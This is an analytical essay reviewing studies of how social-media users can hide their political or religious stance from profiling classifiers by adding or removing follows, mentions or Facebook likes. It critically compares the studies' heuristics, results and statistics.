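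*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) later closes much of this gap. It uses the ordinary Hamming distance, which counts the features on which two rows differ, and keeps k fixed. It shows that deciding whether a given number of feature changes can flip a label is still NP-complete. The result allows additions and removals together, so it doesn't exactly match either of the restricted cases, but it does show that the difficulty isn't just due to an unusual distance.

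NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real instances are far easier. In the same paper, Barceló and colleagues used standard solvers to find solutions for nearest-neighbour classifiers with k = 1, taking under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. One solution turned a handwritten 4 into a 9 by changing 13 of 784 pixels. A table of follows can have hundreds of thousands of columns, so the same solvers might struggle with it. Even so, Waniek and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they call it "hopeless" to seek an optimal set of changes.

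### Why linear classifiers are easier

Choosing which features to change is simpler if the observer uses a linear classifier. Each feature adds its own weight to the score regardless of the user's other features, so the evader can judge each change separately.

Suppose the evader wants to lower the score. Adding feature i changes the score by its weight wᵢ, and removing it changes the score by −wᵢ. The gain from a change, gᵢ, is the amount by which it lowers the score:

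gᵢ = −wᵢ if the evader lacks the feature, and gᵢ = wᵢ if the evader has it

The new score is the old score minus the sum of the gains from the changes. If all changes count equally toward a limit of r, the evader should choose the r changes with the largest positive gains. A set that includes a change with a gain of 0.7 but leaves out one with a gain of 1.0 can't be the best, because swapping them would lower the score by another 0.3 with the same number of changes. The evader can also find the smallest number of changes that flips the label by making changes in order, largest gain first, until the score drops below zero.

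*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that a computer can quickly find the fewest feature changes needed to change the output of a linear classifier or decision tree, but that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks with several layers.

In their 2022 study, Waniek and colleagues tested their rules on a support vector machine, logistic regression, naive Bayes and a convolutional neural network. The first three add up one weight per feature, so the real obstacle for the evader is not knowing the weights. They did not test k-nearest neighbours, the only classifier covered by their proof.

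Even the linear case is harder when some changes burden the user more than others. Suppose the total burden can be at most 10. One follow has a burden of 6 and lowers the score by 1.3, and two others have a burden of 5 each and lower it by 1.0 each. An evader who takes the largest gain first picks the follow worth 1.3 and has no room for another. Ranking by gain per unit of burden leads to the same choice. The best option is to take the other two, for a total of 2.0. This is the knapsack problem, which is also NP-complete in its yes-or-no form, but standard methods find an exact solution when the burdens are small whole numbers. An assistant could therefore solve it exactly if it rated each follow from 1 to 5 for how much the user disliked it.

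### The addition and removal heuristics

A heuristic is a rule that usually finds a good solution without guaranteeing the best. The addition heuristic, H+, adds the features that most strongly indicate the opposite stance. The removal heuristic, H−, removes the features that most strongly indicate the evader's own. Neither rule specifies how to measure what a feature indicates. Waniek and colleagues use the weights of a linear support vector machine, and for an evader who is in favour of the topic the procedure goes as follows:

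1. Collect the follows, or the mentions and links, of users whose stance on the topic is known.
2. Train a linear support vector machine on them. Waniek and colleagues searched for the best value of C, the penalty for errors, between 1 and 1,000.
3. Sort the features by weight, from the most negative ("against") to the most positive ("in favour").
4. To add, start at the negative end, skip anything the evader already has, and turn each 0 into a 1. To remove, start at the positive end and turn each 1 into a 0.
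5. Stop when the budget runs out.

An opponent of the topic starts from the other end of the list in each case. The weights depend on the topic and the training data, not on the evader, so two atheists who use the same tool will get the same list of accounts to follow, except for any they already follow.

The addition heuristic has a forerunner in email spam. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describe how spammers insert words typical of legitimate email to get past filters. Adding words is the obvious approach because deleting the sales pitch would defeat the purpose of the message. Similarly, the addition heuristic lets someone who uses Twitter to follow atheist writers keep reading them.

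An evader usually doesn't know which classifier the observer runs or what its weights are. In another paper on spam, Lowd and Meek criticised earlier research for assuming that attackers know the classifier perfectly, and presented efficient ways to reverse engineer a linear one. A spammer can get the feedback this requires by sending a test message to their own inbox and seeing whether it arrives, but a Twitter user gets no such feedback from an observer who classifies people in secret.

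Waniek and colleagues therefore have the evader train its own model and use the weights as a guide to the observer's. The features at the top of the evader's list only need to have substantial weights with the same sign in the observer's model. This is plausible when both models learn from similar people, since a well-known preacher's followers will mostly oppose atheism in either sample. It is less plausible for an account that few training users follow, because its weight may depend on who happened to be in the sample.

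### A worked example

A hypothetical user follows five accounts with weights of +1.0, +0.8, +0.6, +0.4 and +0.2. The constant (the bias) is zero, so the user's score is 3.0 and the classifier labels them as in favour. The three most useful accounts to add have weights of −1.2, −1.0 and −0.9. The table shows the score after each change, first with a bias of zero and then with a bias of −0.5.

| Changes made | Adding, bias 0 | Removing, bias 0 | Adding, bias −0.5 | Removing, bias −0.5 |
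|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | – | 0.2 | – | −0.3 |
| 5 | – | 0.0 | – | −0.5 |

With a bias of zero, three additions flip the label, but removing all five follows only lowers the score to zero, exactly on the boundary, where the label depends on how the software treats ties. With a bias of −0.5, three additions still flip the label, and so do four removals.

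Removing features can lower the score only so far. Someone who unfollows every account with a positive weight is left with the bias plus the weights of any "against" accounts they already followed. If that sum is positive, removal alone cannot flip the label. For instance, if the bias is +0.5, a user who unfollows everybody is still classified as a supporter. Adding features can keep lowering the score for as long as the evader can find accounts with negative weights, although an observer can slow this down by capping the weights.

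The bias is the score of an empty profile. When most training users are on one side, the bias often favours that side. On a topic with many more opponents than supporters, a supporter who removes everything may well end up with the label "against", while an opponent who does the same probably keeps that label. Removal therefore tends to work better for people who want to look like the majority.

Neither heuristic finds the best three changes in this example, which are adding the accounts weighted −1.2 and −1.0 and unfollowing the one weighted +1.0. With a bias of zero, they lower the score from 3.0 to −0.2, slightly further than three additions would. A tool that ranked additions and removals together would find these three changes. No two changes can flip the label under either bias.

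If these weights came from the evader's own model, a score of −0.1 would be too close to zero to rely on. Suppose the observer's model also gives this user a score of 3.0, but weights the three new accounts at −0.7, −1.1 and +0.1. The observer would then calculate 1.3 and still label the user as in favour. An evader who doesn't know the observer's weights should keep adding accounts until their own score is well below zero. No formula gives the right margin, because it depends on how much the two models differ.

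### Removals that change nothing

Real users often don't follow the accounts that most strongly indicate their stance, a problem the example avoids. Suppose the three strongest "in favour" accounts on the topic have weights of +1.5, +1.3 and +1.1, and the invented user follows none of them. If a tool removes features in the order of the topic's overall list, its first three removals change nothing, because those features are already 0. The score stays at 3.0, and an evader limited to three changes has none left. If the tool looks only at accounts the user follows, three removals lower the score to 0.6.

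AlDayel notes that removal has a weakness, because the features on the list may be absent from the user's profile. Her thesis defines removal as subtracting a fixed set of top features for a stance from the user's own set, so some changes would probably remove nothing. In the 2022 article, the heuristic removes features "from the user's profile", which suggests that they must already be there. Removal had much less effect than addition in later tests. If those tests counted removals of absent features as changes, their results understate what a careful evader could achieve by unfollowing.

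Additions are rarely wasted in this way because most of any user's row is zeros. Aldayel and Magdy (2022), in *Characterizing the role of bots' in polarized stance on social media*, studied more than 4,000 Twitter users and found that the median user followed 602 accounts. In a table with a column for each of the 375,695 accounts in the atheism data, this user would have a 1 in fewer than two of every thousand columns. The proportion is surely higher among the top features, which include many celebrities, but an evader will still find plenty of accounts they don't yet follow.

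### Obscure, automated and deleted accounts

The accounts at the top of the list can have no obvious connection to the topic. Waniek and colleagues illustrate the addition heuristic with an opponent of feminism who is advised to follow accounts that support it. In their survey materials, however, the three followed accounts with the strongest "in favour" weights were Twitter's own fashion account, an account with Islamic religious content and Imran Khan's. The three that most strongly indicated opposition to feminism seem to belong to private individuals. One's entire profile description is "A&N" and another's is "717".

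Two models trained on much the same people can also produce very different lists of the most indicative follows. AlDayel's thesis and the 2022 study both used linear support vector machines on the SemEval users. In the thesis, the follows that most strongly indicated opposition to Hillary Clinton included Fox News and Donald Trump. In the survey materials for the 2022 study, the top three were a self-described explorer, a neuroscientist and an account that posts mysterious messages about visions and secrets. A Clinton supporter who followed the accounts on the second list would have little reason to expect this to mislead a model like the one in the thesis. The two studies agreed much more on the follows that indicated support for her, and both listed the accounts of Hillary Clinton, Bill Clinton and a campaign for her election in 2016.

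These obscure accounts, like Imran Khan's, probably have their weights because the sample is small. An evader can reduce the risk of following accounts that have no effect by preferring those that many training users follow, even if their weights are somewhat smaller. The evader could also train several models on different parts of the data and keep only the accounts that rank high in all of them. Waniek and colleagues did not test either approach.

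Aldayel and Magdy (2022) looked more closely at what kinds of account are predictive. They trained classifiers on seven topics, the five from SemEval plus Brexit and immigration, and ran the 1,000 accounts with the largest weights through Botometer, which estimates from an account's posts and profile whether it is automated. They counted any account that scored above 0.6 out of 1 as a bot.

Bots never made up more than 6 per cent of the accounts that users mentioned, replied to or reposted. Among followed accounts, their share reached 12 to 13 per cent on atheism and climate change. These figures are estimates because Botometer misclassifies some accounts. When Aldayel and Magdy checked the top ten accounts for each topic and stance by hand, their judgements agreed substantially, but not completely, with its labels.

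On average across the topics, people with more than 10,000 followers ran over half of the most predictive accounts, however many of the top accounts Aldayel and Magdy included. So an evader who lists the most predictive accounts will mostly find well-known people and organisations, along with some strangers and some bots.

An evader who chooses bots by name can be misled. Reposts from a bot that told its readers to follow everyone who reposted its message indicated opposition to atheism, though the account had nothing to do with religion. Reposts from a bot that published Bible verses indicated *support* for atheism, so an atheist who reposted those verses to seem religious would have raised the score they wanted to lower, at least in that classifier. Checking the weights helps to avoid this kind of error, but the weights may be due to chance.

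About 19 per cent of the most predictive accounts in the interaction data and 11 per cent of those in the follow data had already been deleted or suspended. For some topics, the share was over 30 per cent. Aldayel and Magdy attribute the difference to old posts, which can mention accounts that no longer exist, whereas a follow list mostly contains accounts that still existed when the researchers collected it. Most of the missing followed accounts must therefore have disappeared between the data collection and the check for bots. If the 11 per cent average held throughout the list, two or three of every 25 recommended follows would be gone.

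A missing account is a minor problem, because a tool can skip it and recommend the next one. It is worse if an account disappears after the evader has followed it, because the follow disappears too and the evader's score moves back towards their real stance. In the worked example, losing any one of the three added accounts would restore the "in favour" label. Bots are a particularly poor choice because platforms regularly suspend them.

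Accounts can also lose their predictive value without disappearing. A campaign account from 2016 may attract few new followers ten years later, and a classifier trained on current users may give it hardly any weight. The evader can still use the old list if the observer's classifier dates from 2016, but needs new data almost every month if the observer retrains it monthly. Waniek and colleagues compare the assistant they envisage to antivirus software, which needs regular updates to remain useful. However, antivirus companies can collect samples of new viruses, while the makers of such an assistant may never see the classifiers they are trying to mislead.

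## Comparing the effect of adding and of removing features

In their 2022 experiment, Waniek and colleagues applied the addition and removal heuristics to the same Twitter users, making up to about 60 changes to each profile. Adding features misled most of the classifiers they tested, while removing features made little difference. In her thesis, AlDayel describes a version of the same experiment that has identical starting scores, and she gives some details that are not in the article.

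### The users and the classifiers

The users had written SemEval tweets for or against one of the competition's five topics. Waniek and colleagues count 2,234 users. Together, these users followed 1,365,075 accounts, mentioned 721,354 accounts and linked to 25,647 web domains.

The experiment probably had fewer users than the 2,875 that Waniek and colleagues list across the five topics. They write that they kept only tweets with a clear stance, but 2,875 is exactly how many tweets Aldayel and Magdy had left in 2019 after losing those from deleted accounts, and that figure includes tweets with no stance. Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2016) report in *SemEval-2016 Task 6* that about a quarter of the full dataset was labelled "neither". The 550 "users" listed for atheism also seem to be tweets, since AlDayel gives 550 tweets by 426 people.

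Waniek and colleagues ran the experiment once with changes to contact features only and once with changes to interaction features only. Both times, they used the weights of a linear support vector machine to choose the changes. They then tested how well four classifiers, all trained on the original profiles, could identify each user's stance.

One of the four was the support vector machine itself. Logistic regression also adds up one weight per feature, but it turns the total into a probability and sets the weights so that the probabilities fit the training labels. Naive Bayes calculates its weights from how often each feature occurs on each side. The convolutional neural network had three layers. Such networks slide small filters along the input to find local patterns, which suits images because neighbouring pixels are usually related, but neighbouring columns in a table of follows may not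 be.

The table shows the F1 scores before any changes.

| Classifier | Average: contacts | Average: interactions | In favour: contacts | In favour: interactions | Against: contacts | Against: interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 79.07 | 79.46 | 71.55 | 72.00 | 86.59 | 86.92 |
| Logistic regression | 80.52 | 79.26 | 73.42 | 71.30 | 87.62 | 87.21 |
| Naive Bayes | 76.59 | 81.96 | 70.82 | 76.66 | 82.37 | 87.25 |
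| Convolutional network | 75.40 | 73.48 | 62.25 | 62.36 | 88.56 | 84.61 |
| Random baseline | 62.67 | 62.67 | 51.16 | 51.16 | 74.18 | 74.18 |

The support vector machine scores about eight points higher on follows than the 71.39 Aldayel and Magdy reported for the same method. Most of the gain probably comes from leaving out tweets with no stance, which a two-label classifier always gets wrong.

### What the random baseline means

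The random baseline labels a user "against" with a probability equal to the share of opponents among the topic's training users. On a single topic, its average F1 would be about 50. If a share p of the users are against, its precision and recall for "against" are both p, so its F1 is also p. Its F1 for "in favour" is 1 − p, and the average of the two is one half.

Pooling the five topics raises the baseline to 62.67, because the baseline has information about which side is larger on each topic. Giving everyone the more common label for their topic does better still. If we take the shares that Mohammad and colleagues report for the SemEval test tweets and leave out the "neither" tweets, this rule is right 81 per cent of the time and has an average F1 of about 72.

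The support vector machine is hardly more accurate than that. With two labels, F1 equals twice the number of correct labels for a stance, divided by that same figure plus the total number of errors. So if there are E errors and the F1 for a stance is F, the number of correct labels for that stance is

E × F / (2(1 − F))

On follows, this gives 1.26E correct labels for supporters and 3.23E for opponents. Adding the E errors gives a total of 5.49E users, so about 18 per cent of the labels are wrong and 82 per cent are right, only one percentage point better than the common-label rule. Follows mainly help the classifier find people who hold the less common view. Its F1 for "in favour" is 72, compared with about 56 for the common-label rule.

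The comparison is approximate because the 2022 data lack the deleted accounts. However, an observer who learned nothing from profiles could easily beat the random baseline, so pushing a classifier below that baseline still leaves the observer with a good guess.

### How far the scores fell

Adding features pushed three of the four classifiers below the random baseline. The convolutional network was the most resistant, so the other three must be the support vector machine, logistic regression and naive Bayes. Removing features had a negligible effect on three of the four. Waniek and colleagues plot the scores after the changes but don't tabulate them, though both works give approximate numbers of additions. AlDayel writes that about four brought performance close to random. In their supplement, Waniek and colleagues treat 25 changes as enough to hide a stance effectively.

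Changing contacts and changing interactions had similar effects, and Waniek and colleagues conclude that users can choose whichever they prefer. However, the starting scores come from separate classifiers for the two kinds of feature, so in each test the user seems to have changed the only kind of evidence the classifier used. An observer who combined both kinds would still have one unaltered set, such as the mentions of a user who followed new accounts but kept mentioning the same people.

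AlDayel's figure of four follows is surprisingly low, since four would be less than 1 per cent of a typical follow list. It is also easy to misread, because a classifier that does no better than the random baseline still gets many labels right. The baseline's two F1 scores imply that it is right about 66 per cent of the time.

Before any changes, the support vector machine labels about 82 of every 100 users correctly. To lower its average F1 to 62.67, between 11 and 18 of those correct labels have to flip, depending on whether they belong to supporters or opponents. So if four additions brought the classifier to the baseline, they hid the stance of at most about one in five of the users it had labelled correctly. These were probably users whose scores were already near zero. Users with a more typical profile for their side would need more additions, and the supplement's figure of 25 is a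 safer guide.

### Misleading a classifier with another classifier's weights

An evader seldom knows the observer's classifier, so Waniek and colleagues chose the changes using one classifier, a support vector machine, and tested them on four. The test on the support vector machine is the easiest for the evader, who uses the same method as the observer and, as far as the article indicates, the same training data. The evader therefore has the observer's weights, or something very close to them.

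The results for logistic regression and naive Bayes are more informative. The changes misled both, although the evader had used neither to choose them. All three classifiers give each feature its own weight and learned from the same users, so they will usually agree on which side a popular account indicates. With the usual smoothing, the weight of account j in naive Bayes is

ln((f_j + 1) / (N_f + d)) − ln((a_j + 1) / (N_a + d))

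where f_j and a_j are the numbers of supporters and opponents in the training data who follow the account, N_f and N_a are the total numbers of follows on each side, and d is the number of columns. If two supporters and 30 opponents follow a preacher, and the totals are equal, the weight is ln(3/31), or about −2.3. A support vector machine would calculate a different number, but it would almost certainly be negative too.

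This shows that the changes can transfer from one algorithm to another, but not that they transfer from one group of training users to another, which a real evader would also need. An observer in an immigration office will not have trained a model on the same few thousand people that a browser add-on's model was trained on. Waniek and colleagues could have tested this by training the evader's model on half of the users and the observer's on the other half. The changes would probably have been less effective, because many of the large weights the models learn from these data depend on who was in the sample.

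The convolutional network held up much better, with a fall that AlDayel describes as only fractional. Waniek and colleagues argue that a few changes cannot easily alter a neural network's output when its input rows are so long. But the three linear classifiers had rows drawn from the same features, and a few changes did alter their output. Image classifiers also take in many thousands of numbers, and researchers have often fooled them with changes too small for a person to notice, usually by using the network's own weights, or those of a similar network, to find the changes. The evader in the 2022 experiment used a support vector machine, so the result may only show that a support vector machine's weights are a poor guide to what a convolutional network has learned.

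The network may also have made little use of the profiles. On follows, its F1 scores were 62 for "in favour" and 89 for "against", compared with about 56 and 88 for the common-label rule. If the network had mostly learned to give the common label for each topic, an evader could add many accounts without changing the predictions much. Those predictions would also give the observer little information beyond a rough estimate of public opinion.

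Waniek and colleagues warn that future deep learning systems may be even harder to hide from. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a small network that had the lowest average score of the four classifiers before anyone tried to mislead it. They did not test a system that also uses the text of a user's posts, as many newer ones do.

### Why removal did so little

Waniek and colleagues suggest that removal fails because the user still has other features that indicate their true stance, while addition adds evidence for the opposite one. The remaining features can't be the whole explanation, because addition leaves all the old evidence in place. In a linear classifier, removing a feature with a weight of +0.3 has the same effect as adding one with a weight of −0.3. Removal can only do worse if the features on the removal list have weights of smaller magnitude than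 those on the addition list, or if the user doesn't have them.

The weights could be small because the evidence is spread across many accounts. Suppose a user follows 600 accounts, each with a weight of +0.002, for a score of 1.2. Each unfollow lowers the score by only 0.002, so unfollowing 60 accounts lowers it to 1.08. Following four new accounts with weights of −0.35 each would instead lower it from 1.2 to −0.2 and flip the label.

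Real profiles are large enough for this to be plausible. The median user in AlDayel's seven-topic dataset followed 602 accounts and interacted with 1,288. Removing 60 would still leave them with 90 per cent of their follows or 95 per cent of their interactions. Most followed accounts also have very few followers among the users studied. For atheism, AlDayel counts 740,878 follows, apparently including repeats, and 375,695 different followed accounts, so the average account had about two followers in the data, which isn't much for a classifier to learn from.

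AlDayel's own explanation is that some removals change nothing, because the list can contain features the user doesn't have. The article doesn't discuss this problem, although its figures seem to be the same as hers.

An experimenter could test these explanations by limiting the removal list to features the user has. Removal should then work much better if absent features are the problem, but should still do little if the evidence is spread thinly. AlDayel, Waniek and colleagues don't report how many removals changed anything, so their results fit either explanation or both. Data from which researchers delete only traces that a person really has, such as Facebook likes, offer a better test.

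A tool that recommends removals can easily skip accounts the user doesn't follow. But when the evidence of a user's stance is spread thinly across many features, the tool can only recommend hundreds of removals, and few people will unfollow half the accounts they read to hide one opinion.

### Why opponents found it easier to hide

Adding features generally worked better for people against a topic than for people in favour of it. Waniek and colleagues welcome this result because opponents also had more trouble recognising the features that reveal their stance and usually wanted more privacy.

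The direction of the result is odd. On four of the five topics, most of the training users are opponents, so one would expect the classifiers to lean towards "against". It should then be easier to make them misclassify a supporter as an opponent than the reverse.

Climate change may account for much of this difference. About 40 per cent of the "in favour" tweets in the SemEval test data concern climate, going by the shares that Mohammad and colleagues report. Aldayel and Magdy's data has only eight training tweets against the climate statement, so a classifier can learn few strong signs of opposition. People who want to hide their concern about the climate therefore have few useful features to add. When Waniek and colleagues pool the topics, these users make supporters in general look hard to hide. Separate curves for each topic would show whether the difference remains once climate is excluded.

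Supporters of a cause may also gather around a few obvious accounts, while its opponents belong to several different groups. For example, many of Hillary Clinton's supporters followed her, but her opponents might have been conservatives, socialists or people who simply disliked her. If so, the strongest "in favour" accounts would have larger weights than the strongest "against" accounts, and opponents would have more effective accounts to add than supporters would. Nobody has tested this on the 2022 data.

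Waniek and colleagues suggest that supporters could benefit from the difference by restating their stance. An atheist, for example, could hide being *against religion* instead of *in favour of atheism*. The researchers couldn't test this because the SemEval data have no pairs of opposite topics, but simple reasoning suggests that renaming the topic wouldn't help. If the observer swaps the two labels of a linear classifier, every weight changes sign but people are still divided the same way, so the evader would add the same accounts and get the same result. A new topic could only help if the observer trained the classifier on different people, and the evader can't control which topic the observer chooses.

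### Whether the classifiers learned from altered profiles

The two accounts of the experiment differ on an important point, which data the classifiers were trained on. Waniek and colleagues write that they trained the classifiers on the original data, before changing any features. AlDayel writes that she trained the four models on the "substitute feature set", meaning the altered profiles.

If the article is right, the experiment measures evasion. The scores fell steeply, so AlDayel can't have both trained and tested the models on altered profiles. In that case the scores should have risen, because every atheist in the training data would have followed the accounts that most strongly indicate religious belief, and every opponent of atheism would have followed Richard Dawkins. A classifier trained on these people would learn that following Dawkins is a sign of opposition to atheism, and would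 recognise both groups more easily than before.

Training on altered profiles and testing on the originals could also lower the scores, but that would be poisoning, not evasion.

AlDayel most likely ran the experiment as the article describes and worded the passage loosely. Her starting scores match the article's to the second decimal place, and she labels them as coming from before the hiding process. The same passage gives the setting for logistic regression as "LGBTQ", where the article has "lbfgs", a method for finding the weights. Her figure of four additions should therefore apply to a classifier that has not been trained on altered profiles, but it may no longer apply once the observer retrains the classifier on them.

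### When a wrong label reveals the stance

Waniek and colleagues treat a lower F1 score as better hiding, all the way down to zero. That makes sense for an evader who wants an unsuspecting observer to assign the wrong label. But if F1 is zero for both stances, every label is wrong, and an observer who knew this could find everyone's true stance by reversing the labels.

The same applies, less strongly, to any score well below chance. A label reveals least about a person's stance when supporters and opponents are equally likely to get it. Adding more features past that point makes the label informative again, because people become more likely to get the opposite side's label.

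Whether the observer can use it depends on how many people have altered their profiles and whether the observer can tell who they are. Suppose a classifier labels 82 per cent of ordinary users correctly but only 10 per cent of users who have made many additions. If a share s of all users have done so, the classifier is right about

0.82 − 0.72s

of them. This falls to one half when s is about 0.44. Until then, an observer who can't pick out the altered profiles does better to believe the labels than to reverse them. A few evaders among millions of ordinary users are therefore fairly safe from this trick.

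Evaders are much less safe if the observer can identify them. The observer could then reverse the classifier's label and be right about 90 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for people who have hidden nothing. A popular tool could make evaders easy to recognise by recommending nearly the same accounts to everyone with the same stance. Few real opponents of atheism follow all 25 of the accounts that best predict that stance, and a user who follows all 25 in one afternoon would look unusual whatever their beliefs.

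An observer who suspects tampering but isn't sure can also ignore the profile and assume the person holds the most common view. In the SemEval data, that means guessing that the person is against atheism. This guess would hide an atheist's stance but reveal a believer's, whatever either of them changed in their profile.

### A better stopping point

People who want to pass as the other side need a comfortable margin, as in the worked example, because the observer's weights will differ from their own. Those who would rather reveal nothing should stop earlier, once the observer can guess their stance no better from their profile than from public opinion.

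Logistic regression makes that point easy to calculate, because it turns a score s into a probability of support:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a quarter of the population supports a topic. An observer with no data on a person would put their probability of support at 0.25. To match this, the evader needs a score of ln(0.25/0.75), or about −1.1. A score of zero is too high because it gives a probability of 0.5, twice the average. A score of −4 gives a probability below 0.02 and makes the evader look like a firm opponent. This disguise is useful while it works, but it also reveals the most if the observer learns to reverse it.

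The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are realistic and that the evader has a good estimate of public opinion. It also has to work on a classifier the evader has never seen. An assistant could calculate the probability with several models trained on different people and stop when their average is close to the population's. This would be inexact, but better than a fixed number of changes. In the 2022 experiment, everyone had the same number of changes at each point on the curve. After four additions, someone who started near the boundary could look like a firm opponent, while someone who follows dozens of atheist writers would still look like an atheist. The average F1 might be close to chance, even though the observer could classify both groups from the size of their scores.

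With the figures above, a tool could also pick 44 per cent of its users at random, flip their labels and leave everyone else alone. An observer who knew that somebody used the tool would then learn nothing from that person's label. But an unsuspecting observer would still classify most of the other 56 per cent correctly, and those users might not be pleased that a program they installed to hide their opinions had, by chance, done nothing for them.

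### The missing neutral label

Many users would probably prefer to look as if they had no opinion. Waniek and colleagues consider this impractical because most stance classifiers have only two labels. They also write that an atheist who uses their method will appear "not proatheism" rather than against atheism, but with two labels these are the same. The University of Edinburgh correctly says in its announcement that the tool makes algorithms "fail to discover people's real stance", but the algorithms still assign them a stance.

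The SemEval competition used three labels, so an evader might be able to aim for looking undecided. The third label, "neither", mostly means that a tweet gives no clue about its author's stance, which would suit an evader who only wants to hide theirs. However, the label describes a single tweet, and a user's profile may contain many clues even if one of their tweets has none. This may partly explain why Aldayel and Magdy's classifiers did worse with three labels than with two.

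Removal might work better against a classifier with a third label. Someone who deletes the clearest signs of support without adding any of opposition leaves less evidence of either stance, and a classifier with a "neither" label could apply it to such a profile. The two-label test counts removal as a success only if it flips the predicted stance. An observer could get a similar third label from logistic regression by leaving anyone with a probability between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 unlabelled. Neither the article nor the thesis tests the heuristics against a classifier that can leave users unlabelled.

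## What other studies of adding and removing traces found

In the 2022 Twitter experiment, removing follows and mentions had little effect on most classifiers. Removing Facebook likes worked much better in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2015), a working paper that later appeared in the journal *Big Data*. On average, users had to hide only seven or eight likes to stop an inference about a personal trait. One reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues chose the removals separately for each person. Another is that they used a much easier definition of success.

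### Hiding the right likes

Cloaking means hiding chosen traces from a predictive model so that it no longer draws an unwanted inference. Chen and colleagues propose a "cloaking device" that a platform could offer. It would show users which likes led to an inference and let them hide those likes from the model while keeping them visible to friends.

The data came from 164,883 Americans who agreed to share their Facebook information through the myPersonality app. Chen and colleagues built models for 23 traits, including political party, religion, sexual orientation and drug use. Each model condensed a person's likes into 100 broad patterns and then applied logistic regression to those patterns. Both steps are linear, so the researchers could combine them into one weight per page, as in the linear stance classifiers described earlier.

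An advertiser only needs to pick the most promising people, not label everyone, so Chen and colleagues assumed that the observer targets the 10 per cent of users with the highest scores for a trait. To get a user off this list, they removed the user's likes one at a time in order of weight, largest first, until the score fell below the cutoff. For a linear model, this finds the smallest possible set of likes to remove. The algorithm printed in the paper leaves out the check that the user has each like, but the text explicitly includes it.

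Users on the list for "is Democrat" had to hide 8.5 likes on average, or 1.7 per cent of all their likes, and no other trait required a smaller share. The average over the 23 traits was 7.5 likes, or 3.1 per cent, and the largest share was 9.6 per cent, for "is Muslim". Individuals varied a lot. Chen and colleagues plot the scores of two men whom the model rated as likely to be gay. One man's score dropped sharply after fewer than ten removals, while the other's hardly changed.

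To find out how much the connections between likes matter, the researchers also gave every user a random set of likes. Each user kept the same number of likes and each page kept its popularity, but the likes were no longer related to each other or to the trait. In this artificial population, hiding fewer than two likes was enough to escape the list for all but three traits, and hiding fewer than four was enough for every trait. Real users had to hide several times as many, because someone with a trait tends to show it in many of their likes.

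### Why false inferences are easier to stop

People the model put on the list by mistake usually had to hide fewer likes to get off it, 5.6 on average compared with 9.9 for people who really had the trait. The gap was widest for "is Muslim", where Muslims had to hide 28 likes and non-Muslims three. Among men on the list for "is gay", gay men had to hide 11 and the others three.

A model may wrongly classify someone as Muslim because of two or three likes that are popular with Muslims. Once those are hidden, little else in the person's profile supports the classification. Chen and colleagues also suggest that if a model mostly ranks the people it gets right above those it gets wrong, the mistaken cases are already closer to the cutoff, so hiding fewer likes moves them below it. In one exception, people with an IQ of at least 130 needed to hide about three likes, while people the model wrongly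 placed in that group needed to hide seven.

This helps people who want to correct a mistake more than people who want to hide an opinion. Someone whose follows, reading and friendships all fit their politics would have many traces to hide, like the Muslim user who had to hide 28 likes.

### Leaving a target list without hiding a stance

The figure for Democrats is low largely because of the cutoff. Almost 60 per cent of the users in that test were Democrats, and the paper's averages imply that about 99 per cent of those on the target list were. A Democrat who hides nine likes and drops just below the top tenth still scores as very probably a Democrat. An advertiser with a fixed budget would skip that user, but an observer who labels everyone as a Democrat or a Republican would almost certainly still label them correctly. In the 2022 experiment, removal had to flip the label, which is much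 harder than moving a user below a cutoff.

A successful removal may hide very little. In a later study, *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) used a larger version of the myPersonality data and a stricter list, which included only the top 5 per cent of scores. One user, whom they call John, has a "Republican" score of 0.161, above the cutoff of 0.148. Hiding two of his 88 likes, the pages "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A" (a fast-food chain), lowers his score to 0.140 and takes him off the list.

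If these scores are probabilities, as logistic regression scores normally are, John's estimated chance of being a Republican fell from 16 to 14 per cent when he hid the two likes. About 10 per cent of the users in the data were Republicans, so an observer who saw the score itself would still think him more likely than average to be one. On the log-odds scale, where each like has a fixed effect, hiding the two likes moved his score only about a third of the way to that average.

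### How a firm can make likes harder to hide

Chen and colleagues also considered a firm that wants to appear to give users control while still being able to target them. The firm could switch from logistic regression to naive Bayes, which estimates each page's weight separately.

In an invented example, five pages about the same candidate have almost the same fans. Logistic regression can divide the weight among them, perhaps giving each page +0.2 for a total of 1.0. Naive Bayes gives each page the full +1.0 it would get on its own, for a total of 5.0. If the cutoff is 0.5 in both models, someone who likes all five pages can fall below it by hiding three of them under logistic regression, but has to hide all five under naive Bayes. This double counting is the effect Chen and colleagues had in mind.

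| Trait | Likes to hide, logistic regression | Likes to hide, naive Bayes | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 8.5 (1.7%) | 61.7 (10.6%) | 0.889 | 0.822 |
| Muslim | 11.7 (9.6%) | 31.1 (46.5%) | 0.949 | 0.894 |
| Gay | 5.7 (3.8%) | 20.6 (15.3%) | 0.890 | 0.784 |
| Female | 10.0 (1.9%) | 377.4 (25.9%) | 0.922 | 0.667 |
| Average of all 23 traits | 7.5 (3.1%) | 56.8 (14.8%) | – | – |

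AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the trait gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Chen and colleagues put the average loss from switching at 5 per cent, excluding gender, but the values in their appendix give a larger loss of about 0.07. For gender, naive Bayes loses most of the model's predictive value, so the 377 likes would protect an inference that isn't worth much to the firm. The political result is more worrying, because a firm that accepts a fall in AUC from 0.889 to 0.822 makes a Democrat hide seven times as many likes.

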